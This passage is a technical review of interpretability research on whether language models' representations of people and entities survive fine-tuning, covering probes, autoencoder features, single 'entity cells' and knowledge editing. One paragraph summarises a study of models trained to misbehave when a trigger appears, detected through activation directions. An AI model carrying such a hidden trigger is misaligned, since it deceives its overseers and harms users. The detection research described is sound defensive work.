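Du and colleagues also copied activations between the models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned one, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that training kept the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model can't use. In Prakash and colleagues' study, however, activations from the fine-tuned model, Goat, did work in the base model, LLaMA. One possible reason for the difference is that Prakash and colleagues copied only the output of a few selected heads, while Du and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at a token, including anything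 training had added to it. Another is that conversational training may change a model in ways that arithmetic training does not.

Some directions for steering a model transferred better than others between the base and fine-tuned models. The direction that separates true from false statements was much the same before and after training, and researchers could use the base model's version to intervene on the fine-tuned model. A direction for refusing harmful requests worked in the base model when it came from the fine-tuned model, but one from the base model had only limited effect in the fine-tuned model. This difference makes sense if training most changes the behavior it targets, since developers fine-tune models specifically to refuse such requests. Training that targets how a model treats particular people might then disturb entity tracking more than training on arithmetic did.

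### Reusing a probe on a successor

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models fine-tuned from it. He trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applied it unchanged to two fine-tuned successors of that model. One was the chat model made by the base model's developer. The other was a *distilled* model, which the company DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's stronger reasoning model.

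The training data contained pairs like "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that the probes could not classify prompts by alarming words alone. Tsatsos measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

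The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had nevertheless rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two kinds of prompt formed equally round clouds of points and only the angle θ mattered, the old probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. For the distilled models, that would be 82 to 86 per cent, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, so the angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. A probe measures activations only along its own direction, so any part of the rotation along which prompts barely vary makes no difference to it. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts.

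The probes raised many false alarms, which the AUC does not show. On a second set of prompts, not used in training, they wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38 to 68 per cent. Distillation preserved the order of the scores better than their values, so a developer who reused a probe without resetting its threshold could get many more false alarms.

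The study also included no causal test. What survived fine-tuning may partly be a response to alarming vocabulary, since fine-tuning is unlikely to change how a model represents the word "kill". On the second set, a classifier given only the text scored 0.64, while the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84.

Tsatsos also summarises mixed results from other studies. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B and used it to reconstruct the chat version's activations. This preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly for Gemma v1 2B. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base-model autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8 per cent less well in the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and that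 the base model's features remained relevant but activated in different patterns. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and used directions in the activations to detect the trigger. These directions worked across models with different hidden goals only when the models shared the same base.

### Following a feature through training

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can miss changes in between. Several recent studies save versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training and apply the same probe or autoencoder to each one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes for truth on the unmodified model and applies them to later checkpoints. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) trains Gemma 3 1B on four different tasks and measures the change with autoencoders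 from before that training.

Some changes from fine-tuning seem quite narrow. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of the autoencoder's features. A feature that stood for a resident would then be more likely to survive training on something else.

But the measure of change matters a great deal for questions about people. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines the drift of a feature *f* as

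Δ<sub>f</sub> = *ā*<sub>f</sub>(*T*) − *ā*<sub>f</sub>(0)

where *ā*<sub>f</sub>(*t*) is the feature's average activation over a set of texts at checkpoint *t*, and *T* is the last checkpoint. This is a sensible way to find features that training strengthens or weakens. It could miss a change of referent completely. Suppose a feature has the value 4 on a text about Mrs Okafor and 0 on a text about Mr Lindqvist, and training reverses the two. The average is 2 before and after, so the drift is zero, although the feature now responds to the other person. How often the feature is active doesn't change either.

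*From Weights to Features* (2026) instead averages the size of the change on each text, ignoring its sign. In this example the average is 4, which would at least alert the developer. The developer could also make the opposite mistake and infer a change in function where there is none. If a feature's direction rotates by 30 degrees and the model's later layers adjust to it, a reading of 10 along the old direction falls to about 8.7, though the feature's function is the same. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to test which person the feature responds to and how it affects the model's answers.

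### Reading who is who after training a model to lie

The studies of probes and features discussed so far were about harm, truth or mathematics. Feng and colleagues came closer to the developer's problem with *propositional probes*, which decode statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They used Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and passages describing two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

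The method has two steps. Four simple probes first look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. Each attribute then goes to the name with which it has the highest *binding similarity*:

*d*(*Z*<sub>s</sub>, *Z*<sub>t</sub>) = *Z*<sub>s</sub><sup>T</sup> *U S*<sup>2</sup> *U*<sup>T</sup> *Z*<sub>t</sub>

Here *Z*<sub>s</sub> and *Z*<sub>t</sub> are the activations at two tokens, *U* contains the 50 directions of the binding subspace, out of 5,120 dimensions, and *S* contains their weights. To find these directions, the researchers first moved both people's labels to the midpoint between the two labels, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country, made together, would restore the right answer.

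They scored the results in two ways. "Exact" is the share of passages for which the probes recovered all six facts and nothing else. "Overlap" is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the true and recovered lists combined. If the probes find all six attributes but assign one to the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. If they assign three to the wrong people, it is 3/9, or 0.33.

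The researchers fine-tuned Tulu to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages, to see what the probes would find in a model that lies.

| Passages | Exact, model's answers | Exact, probes | Overlap, model's answers | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English sentences | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
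| Spanish stories, after fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

After fine-tuning, the model's answers were always wrong, but the probes still recovered most of the facts. This is in one respect a harder test than arithmetic, because the training targeted questions about the people in the text. The training seems to have changed what the model said about these people much more than how it distinguished them. If Feng and colleagues used the probes they had fitted before fine-tuning, as their description suggests, the directions for names, attributes and binding also stayed roughly the same.

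The losses are serious for anyone who needs a complete record, because the probes got every fact right in only 9 per cent of passages, down from 26 per cent. With three people in a passage, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, so tracking forty residents is a long way off. The record can also be wrong from the start. The probes were still biased when a passage contradicted stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, though less so than the model's answers.

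### A procedure that works for anyone

In the box experiments, most of the pointer's heads recurred and each group did the same job, so the mechanism largely persisted in both location and function. The experiments cannot show that a referent persisted, because every prompt put random objects in boxes with random letters. A circuit that finds the third object would work equally well for finding the third resident, regardless of who she was. If the arithmetic training had made LLaMA confuse two women called Anna Weber whom it knew from its original training data, every number in the comparison of the four models could still have been the same.

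The people in Feng and colleagues' passages have the same limitation. The researchers drew the name "Greg" from a list, and this Greg exists only in his passage. The probes showed that a fine-tuned model could still connect him with his job, but there was no earlier Greg he could be the same person as.

The training was also mild, because learning arithmetic does not require a model to change how it handles people. The distilled models changed much more, but Tsatsos tested them only on harmful requests. None of these experiments trained a model on new texts about particular people and then tested whether it could still distinguish them. The developer would use that kind of training if she wanted to avoid describing her residents in every prompt.

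If she puts a description in every prompt, the results are fairly encouraging. The model would rely on its general procedure for tracking people, which survived light training in the one model family where researchers traced it. She would still have to test the new model on lists of forty and reset the thresholds of any probes. A stored pointer to Mrs Okafor is more vulnerable, because it consists of the weights that fine-tuning changes. Researchers have mostly looked for such pointers to famous people, who appear in a model's training data.

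## Neurons and clusters that stand for particular well-known people

Clusters of activations and single neurons both provide evidence of stored pointers, the structures a model uses to retrieve what it learned about a person in training. In several models, activations at different mentions of the same person or place lie close together. In one model, single neurons seem to give access to particular famous names, and nearly all of these neurons were still in the same place after the model's developer turned it into a chatbot.

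### Sorting mentions by what they refer to

"Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and newspapers call one rugby team both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call the first problem ambiguity and the second variability. They tested how GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral 7B handle both. Their data consist of about 160,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities of many kinds, with each mention labeled with its true referent.

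For each mention, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name. A model has not yet processed the rest of the sentence at that point, so they gave it every sentence twice in a row and used the name's second occurrence.

They then averaged the activations for each entity to get its *centroid*, and assigned every mention to the nearest centroid. The mentions nearest to Barack Obama's centroid are his *cluster*, and the mentions that really refer to him are his *class*. Two scores measure how well these match:

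purity = (mentions in the cluster from its most common class) / (all mentions in the cluster)

inverse purity = (mentions of the entity that are in its own cluster) / (all mentions of the entity)

Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Barack and ten of Michelle, and Barack's cluster has eight of his and four of hers. Its purity is 8/12, or 0.67, because it includes mentions of Michelle. Its inverse purity is 8/10, or 0.80, because two of his mentions are elsewhere. Either score alone is easy to maximize, since a cluster containing every mention would have perfect inverse purity and a cluster with a single mention would have perfect purity. Sakata and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, which is 0.73 here.

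Some names are harder than others, and for ambiguity the measure of difficulty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of a name's mentions that refer to entity *i*. In the data, "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of about 0.2. "Oxford" means the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives about 1.2. For variability, the measure is how many letters one would have to change to turn one of an entity's names into another.

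The researchers plotted F1 against difficulty and took the area under the curve, which is roughly the average F1 over easy and hard names. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for varied ones. (The two ranges come from data grouped in different ways, so they don't show that namesakes are easier than nicknames.)

Most of the separation appears in the early layers. In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. The country of Georgia and the American state start with the same vector, but by layer 8 the rest of the sentence has clearly separated them. The score for varied names rose from 0.30 to 0.81 over the same layers, then fell in later layers, perhaps because those layers help predict the next word instead.

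Before measuring distances, Sakata and colleagues compressed each activation to 20 numbers, because in thousands of dimensions even random vectors scored almost perfectly. Their method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The scores therefore show that such directions exist, but not that identity is the main difference between activations. The labels can't explain the whole result, because FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, did clearly worse even though the labels were used in the same way.

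Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model can use this information. They asked Llama-2 13B whether "X" referred to, for example, San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced the activation at "X" with one from a mention of one of the two cities. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did only slightly better on entities with better-separated clusters (the correlation was 0.18).

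When two names for the same thing fail to cluster, the model may treat them as names for different things. Llama-2 7B completed sentences such as "[name] was founded in" consistently across an organisation's different names 71 per cent of the time when the names were similar, but only 39 per cent of the time when they were not. Each group had only 20 organisations. A basketball team known as both Saski Baskonia and Taugrés had an F1 score of only 0.5.

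A good score on telling namesakes apart doesn't prove that the model stores a separate pointer to each of them. Sentences about the state of Georgia tend to mention other American places, which could be enough to move the activation away from the country's. A dentist and a singer both called Anna Weber would probably separate for the same reason. Two residents of one care home who shared a name would be harder to tell apart, because they would appear in similar sentences.

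### Common names and rare ones

Many names span several tokens. One tokenizer splits "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", so a model has to gather information about all four in one place to treat the name as a unit. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether the activation at the last token is enough to recover the whole name.

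They took this activation from a sentence in a news dataset and fed it back into the same model as if it were the first token of a new text. After it they placed a vector trained to work like the instruction "write out this name". The model no longer had access to the original sentence. Models from the Pythia and Phi families, with up to 7 billion parameters, reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly. Activations from the middle layers worked best.

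The models apparently handle names in a special way. To check whether the last token simply carries a trace of whatever came before it, Morand and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including the training, with random stretches of three tokens in place of names. The best model reproduced only 9 per cent of these stretches.

A name's frequency mattered more than its length. The models could often recover a common name from its last token alone, almost as if it were a single word in their vocabulary, but they usually couldn't recover a rare one. When the researchers let the model see the original sentence as well, it reproduced 93 per cent of all names, because it could copy them from the sentence. Mrs Okafor's full name is probably rare in any training data, so a model would tend to copy it from the report each time instead of recalling it as a unit.

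Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to recover, but it worked worse than using the last token alone for identifying a landmark's country, such as France for the Eiffel Tower. Recovering a name is therefore different from retrieving what the model learned about the person or thing it names.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names more directly. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguished the two groups, scoring each feature by

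*s* = *f*<sub>known</sub> − *f*<sub>unknown</sub>

where each *f* is the share of entities in that group for which the feature is active. A feature that was active for 90 per cent of known entities and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active for LeBron James, and another for Wilson Brown, a player the researchers had made up.

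These features also affect the chat version of the model. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. The changes were large, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, but strengthening random features did not have the same effect. The "unknown" feature works partly by weakening the attention heads that normally fetch facts from the tokens of a name.

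None of these features represents a particular person, since the same one is active for LeBron James and for a Beatles song. They show only whether the model has something to retrieve. It would have nothing to retrieve about most care-home residents, and if a developer forced the "known" feature on for one of them, the model might confidently invent a life story.

### Looking for a neuron that stands for Obama

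The idea that one cell might stand for one person began as a joke in a 1969 lecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025). In the lecture, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin described a surgeon who removes the cell for a patient's mother and then looks for "grandmother cells".

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such cells in language models. They define an *entity cell* as an MLP neuron that responds to one entity and whose output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, represents that entity.

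They searched for cells for 200 popular entities in seven models, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation *a* of every neuron. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they standardised each reading using the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 generic prompts:

*z* = (*a* − μ) / (σ + ε)

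Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each neuron then gets a stability score for the entity:

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z* + ε)

A neuron scores high if its response to the name is strong and about equal in every prompt. If a neuron has readings of 10 and 12, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so *S* is 121. With readings of 2 and 20, the mean is also 11, but the standard deviation is 9, so *S* is only about 13. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate for that entity's cell.

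The formula has a weakness when there are few prompts, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two per entity. A neuron with readings of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 900, well above the neuron with readings of 10 and 12, although the first neuron responds much less. Qwen2.5-7B, the Alibaba model that gave the clearest results, has more than half a million neurons, so some will produce nearly equal readings by chance. The score also doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to other people.

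The search covered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but for 99 per cent of the entities the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, a concentration that can't be due to chance. Obama's top neuron was neuron 10941 in layer 2.

A strong response, like a successful probe, does not necessarily mean that a neuron matters to the answer. In an audit of 17 models, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) finds that choosing language-specific neurons by how active they are selects different neurons than choosing them by how much they affect the model's predictions. Yona and colleagues chose theirs by activity, so they followed the search with two interventions.

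### Turning a cell down

The suppression test multiplied the cell's activation by a number α, lowered from 1 to −3, and measured how well the model recalled facts about the entity. A recall score of 1 is normal, and the model's performance with unfamiliar names sets the lower reference point. Setting α to −3 for Obama's cell reduced recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123. Recall about Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996.

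Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed the test, meaning that suppressing the cell caused a substantial loss specific to its entity without disrupting the model in general. The other 69, about a third, failed.

Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall, but their test does more than remove a neuron. Setting α to 0 would switch the cell off. Setting it to −3 reverses the cell's usual output and triples it, which could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons would normally be enough to identify him. The result shows that the cell's output has a strong and fairly specific effect on what the model recalls.

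### Switching a cell on without the name

The other test replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". The researchers set the activations at "X" to the average over many entities, so that the model would treat it as an entity, but no particular one. They then raised the activation of Obama's cell and checked whether "Michelle" appeared among the model's five most likely next tokens.

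They tested only entities whose cells had passed the suppression test. Even with the real name in the question, the model got only 109 of 262 questions right by this standard, so they measured the effect on those 109.

| Activations at "X" | Correct answer among the top five |
|---|---|
| The average entity only | 1.8% |
| The average entity, with another entity's cell switched on | 1.8% |
| The average entity, with the right cell switched on | 63.3% |

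Of the 79 entities compared, 41 passed with a single neuron and 42 with a larger set. The activation of one neuron can therefore be enough to select what the model learned about an entity.

The 63.3 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high. For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths, from the cell's usual activation to an extreme exaggeration of it, and reported the best result. They say this may be optimistic and that a follow-up test should use one fixed strength. They also checked only the first token of the answer, which makes long answers easier to count as correct.

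The neuron can have this effect without containing the facts about Obama. Yona and colleagues describe it as an access point to information stored more widely in the model. This is compatible with *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, which gives evidence that many neurons jointly process facts about a relation and that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. The Obama neuron might make Obama the subject, while many other neurons supply the relation "spouse" and the answer.

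### The person or the last word?

A pointer to a person should work whichever name a text uses. Most variant spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons give access to an identity rather than to one string of tokens, but the detailed results cover only one person, one organisation and one city.

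Misspelling a name can change which features it activates. In Ferrando and colleagues' study of Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan" activated the feature for known entities, while "Michael Joordan" activated the one for unknown entities.

The full list of cells in the appendix to Yona and colleagues' paper gives another reason for doubt. Helen of Troy has the same top neuron as the city of Troy. Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. In each pair, both names end in the same word, and the researchers read the neurons at the last token, so some of the cells may respond to a word like "Madrid" more than to what the whole name refers to. The cells for Madrid and the club both passed the suppression test, so passing doesn't guarantee that a neuron is specific to one entity. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam", meanwhile, have different cells.

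Only 48 of the 200 entities are in the category of people, and these did worse than the rest.

| Category | Entities | Passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 (54%) |
| Places | 82 | 56 (68%) |
| Organisations | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Others, mostly films and series | 64 | 45 (70%) |

The 26 include three gods (Krishna, Rama and Thor) and six names that could belong to many people, such as David, Peter and Prince. The other 17 include Abraham Lincoln, Billy Joel and Queen Victoria. George Washington, Elizabeth II and Muhammad Ali all failed despite their fame.

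The prompt "The origin of David" doesn't specify which David is meant, so the "David" cell can at most stand for whoever the name most often refers to. Sakata and colleagues tested whether clusters distinguish between people with the same name, but these experiments didn't test whether cells do. Will Smith's cell passed the suppression test, presumably because of what the model had learned about the actor. If a care home had a resident called Will Smith, his name might activate the same cell, and the model would have to rely on the rest of the text to tell the two men apart.

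### The same cells after instruction tuning

Yona and colleagues repeated their search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions. The top neuron was the same as before for 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama, whose neuron was still number 10941 in layer 2. In the suppression test, 123 neurons passed, compared with 131 in the original model. They don't say how many of the ten entities whose top neuron changed were people, but at least 38 of the 48 people kept the same one.

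Of all the evidence on fine-tuning, this comes closest to showing that a pointer to a named individual survived it. The neuron's location stayed the same in 95 per cent of cases, and its function persisted at least for many of the entities. As before fine-tuning, suppressing Obama's neuron reduced recall about Obama much more than recall about the control, and activating an entity's own neuron worked better than activating another entity's.

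Suppressing the neuron damaged, in particular, answers that are true of Obama and false of most other people, such as the name of his wife. This is some evidence that the neuron stands for Obama rather than someone else. The box experiments on fine-tuned models could not provide such evidence about the referent.

But the training was not a severe test, because it was meant to make the model follow instructions, not to change what it had learned about these entities. Each cell also had its function before this training began and would keep it unless the training moved that function elsewhere. And because the cells are early in the network, part of what survived may be the recognition of a familiar name, which is as necessary for a chatbot as it was for the original model.

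The study compares only one pair of models before and after tuning, though some work on other model families agrees with it. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 2 models, and the features still controlled refusals in the chat version. Du and colleagues found that their maps of where models process facts hardly changed after tuning. When they tested facts that appeared in the tuning data, the maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on those data still correlated at 0.997. Ferrando's features track familiarity in general and Du's maps cover broad regions of the network, so neither result shows that a pointer to one person stayed the same.

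### Weaker results in other models

Qwen2.5-7B may be unusual, so the table compares it with four models from other families by how many of the 200 entities passed both tests. An entity passed the injection test here if switching on up to five neurons restored the right answer to at least 30 per cent of its normal probability and clearly beat the controls. This standard differs from the one used for the 63.3 per cent figure.

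| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection | Passed both, as a share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In the four other families, variant names led to the same top neuron only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Suppression was also less specific in OLMo, where it affected the control as well as the target. Qwen3-8B, a later model from Alibaba, gave intermediate results. Its top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects than in Qwen2.5. Its top neuron for Obama was number 2883 in layer 0, which differs from the number in Qwen2.5, as expected for a separately trained model.

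Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out. Their method may also favour it, because the automatic checks for a trustworthy neuron include whether it is in an early layer, and the top neurons in the other families tended to be deeper. A search for single neurons would also find few in models that spread the same information over many, even if those models recalled the facts just as well. The low numbers are therefore evidence against a universal system of one neuron per entity, but not against stored pointers in these models.

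No independent group appears to have replicated the experiments yet. Repeating them on other pairs of original and tuned models, with many more people and several prompts per person, would show whether the result of 190 out of 200 is typical.

### Residents the model has never read about

All the entities in the search for cells were popular, and Yona and colleagues found reliable cells more often for the more popular ones. Together with the results on rare names, this suggests that a model has a compact stored pointer to a person only if that person appeared many times in its training data. Nobody in these studies tried to create such a pointer for an unknown person and test whether it lasted.

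*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers trained a model on one new fact, then on ten others, one after another, and checked whether it could still answer questions about the original. They repeated this with 24 original facts. The model retained the original in 44 to 48 per cent of cases when they taught the later facts through varied examples, and less often when they taught them by repeating a single statement. How they had taught the original fact made little difference.

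When the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, the original statement was typically still more probable than before the model had learned it. A developer who checked only that probability could wrongly conclude that the model could still answer questions about Mrs Okafor's allergy. If the developer added her forty residents one at a time, she would need to question the model about the earlier ones after each addition, and varied examples would probably work better than one repeated sentence.

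## Editing or removing what a model knows about a person

Further training can disturb a stored pointer by accident, but developers can also change what a model knows on purpose. *Knowledge editing* changes a chosen fact in the model's weights, and *unlearning* tries to remove everything the model learned about someone. Developers use these methods to correct outdated facts or honour privacy requests, but they are also good tests of reference. After an edit to one fact about Pierre Curie, the model may still use his name to refer to the same man, with one fact changed, or it may mix old and new facts into a description that fits nobody.

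### Turning a physicist into a doctor

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To decide where to edit, they looked for where GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves a fact. Adding noise to the tokens of the subject, such as "Space Needle", lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

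ROME therefore edits one MLP layer in the middle of the model. It treats the layer's second weight matrix, *W*, as a table of keys and values, in which multiplying *W* by a key gives the value. The key stands for the subject, and the value for what the model recalls about it. One of the paper's examples changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, in three steps:

1. Find the key, *k*. The method runs the model on short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie", records the MLP's neurons at the last token of the name, and averages them.
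2. Find the value, *v*. The method searches for an output of the layer that makes the model say that Curie's area of work is medicine. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Pierre Curie is a", to preserve what Meng and colleagues call the subject's "essence". (The two aims may conflict here, since "physicist" is a natural way to continue.)
3. Change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

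*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>*k*)

Λ is the difference between the new value and the current one, scaled so that *W*′*k* equals *v* exactly. The matrix *C* describes the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text and helps keep the edit from disturbing other facts.

In a made-up layer, the value (1, 0) means physics and (0, 1) means medicine. The keys for two physicists, Pierre Curie and Robert Millikan, are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both retrieve the physics value. Leaving *C* aside, the edit adds the gap (−1, 1) to a value in proportion to how much of Curie's key the input contains. Curie's value becomes (0, 1), while Millikan's still means physics because his key contains none of Curie's. If Millikan's key were (0.6, 0.8), the edit would shift his value by (−0.6, 0.6), part of the way towards medicine.

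In the experiment, after the edit changed Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie often worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit therefore affected answers to prompts worded differently from the one it used. The model still placed Millikan in astronomy, as it had wrongly done before the edit, whereas two rival editing methods moved him into medicine too. Over 7,500 edits, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in all but a handful of cases, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the researchers reworded the question. For other subjects that shared the original fact, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

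ROME edits are likely to be less reliable for people who share a name. Sakata and colleagues found that the surrounding text separates namesakes, but ROME averages its key over random texts, which removes most of that information. If a model knew of two Anna Webers, a dentist and a singer, an edit to the dentist's profession would probably change the singer's as well.

### Prince's new brother

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers about related facts. For example, a model edited to give the musician Prince a brother called Nicholas Carminowe should also answer that Nicholas has a brother called Prince. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, uses six kinds of question to test each edit. The table illustrates them with Prince and gives the scores that *SUIT*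 (2025) reports for three editing methods on 100 edits to popular entities. The methods are MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, and AlphaEdit and SUIT, both from 2025.

| Test | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
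| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince founded it.) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | Which other sibling does Prince have? | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

The editing methods in the 2023 study had average accuracies of 38 to 66 per cent. They scored at least 86.8 per cent on aliases in every setting, but their scores on logical generalisation varied widely. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on logical generalisation when editing random entities and 5.5 per cent when editing popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because an edit ought to change more facts about them.

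The most worrying result for stable reference concerns relation specificity, which tests whether an edit leaves alone the facts it shouldn't change. Cohen and colleagues limited their test to questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. After being edited with ROME, GPT-2 XL got only 37.6 per cent of the relation-specificity questions right. In a sample of 200 errors of all kinds from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the old answer to a question whose answer should have changed in 20.5 per cent of cases. In 45 per cent it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

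Newer methods do less damage. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that barely affect the knowledge it is protecting, and in the SUIT comparison it kept every existing sibling. But it still lost about four in ten of the unrelated facts, and the logical consequences of edits remained hard to get right. Some recent methods use rules to work out the implied facts and then edit those too, according to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). This makes the model's answers more consistent, but an outside program infers the implied facts instead of the model.

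The zeros in the third row of the table are odd, because the right answer there is the new sibling, as in the alias test. *PropMEND* (2025) notes that models can answer some RippleEdits questions correctly by copying from the edited fact, and copying would have worked here. The edit apparently took effect when a question used one of Prince's names, but not when it described him. One possible reason is that these methods edit the place where the model reads a name, and the model may identify Prince from a description in another way. I would not rely heavily on the zeros, because ROME scored 37.7 per cent on this test in GPT-2 XL in 2023. The samples can also be very small. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tested models that fill in text in any order, the scores of 0.33 and 0.50 for logical generalisation come from nine and eight edits.

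In the 2023 study, putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the edits. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, and this scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. This is another reason for the developer with forty residents to describe Mrs Okafor's changed circumstances in the prompt.

### Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

Meng and colleagues mention that their edits work in one direction only. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limitation in ordinary training. In one example, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

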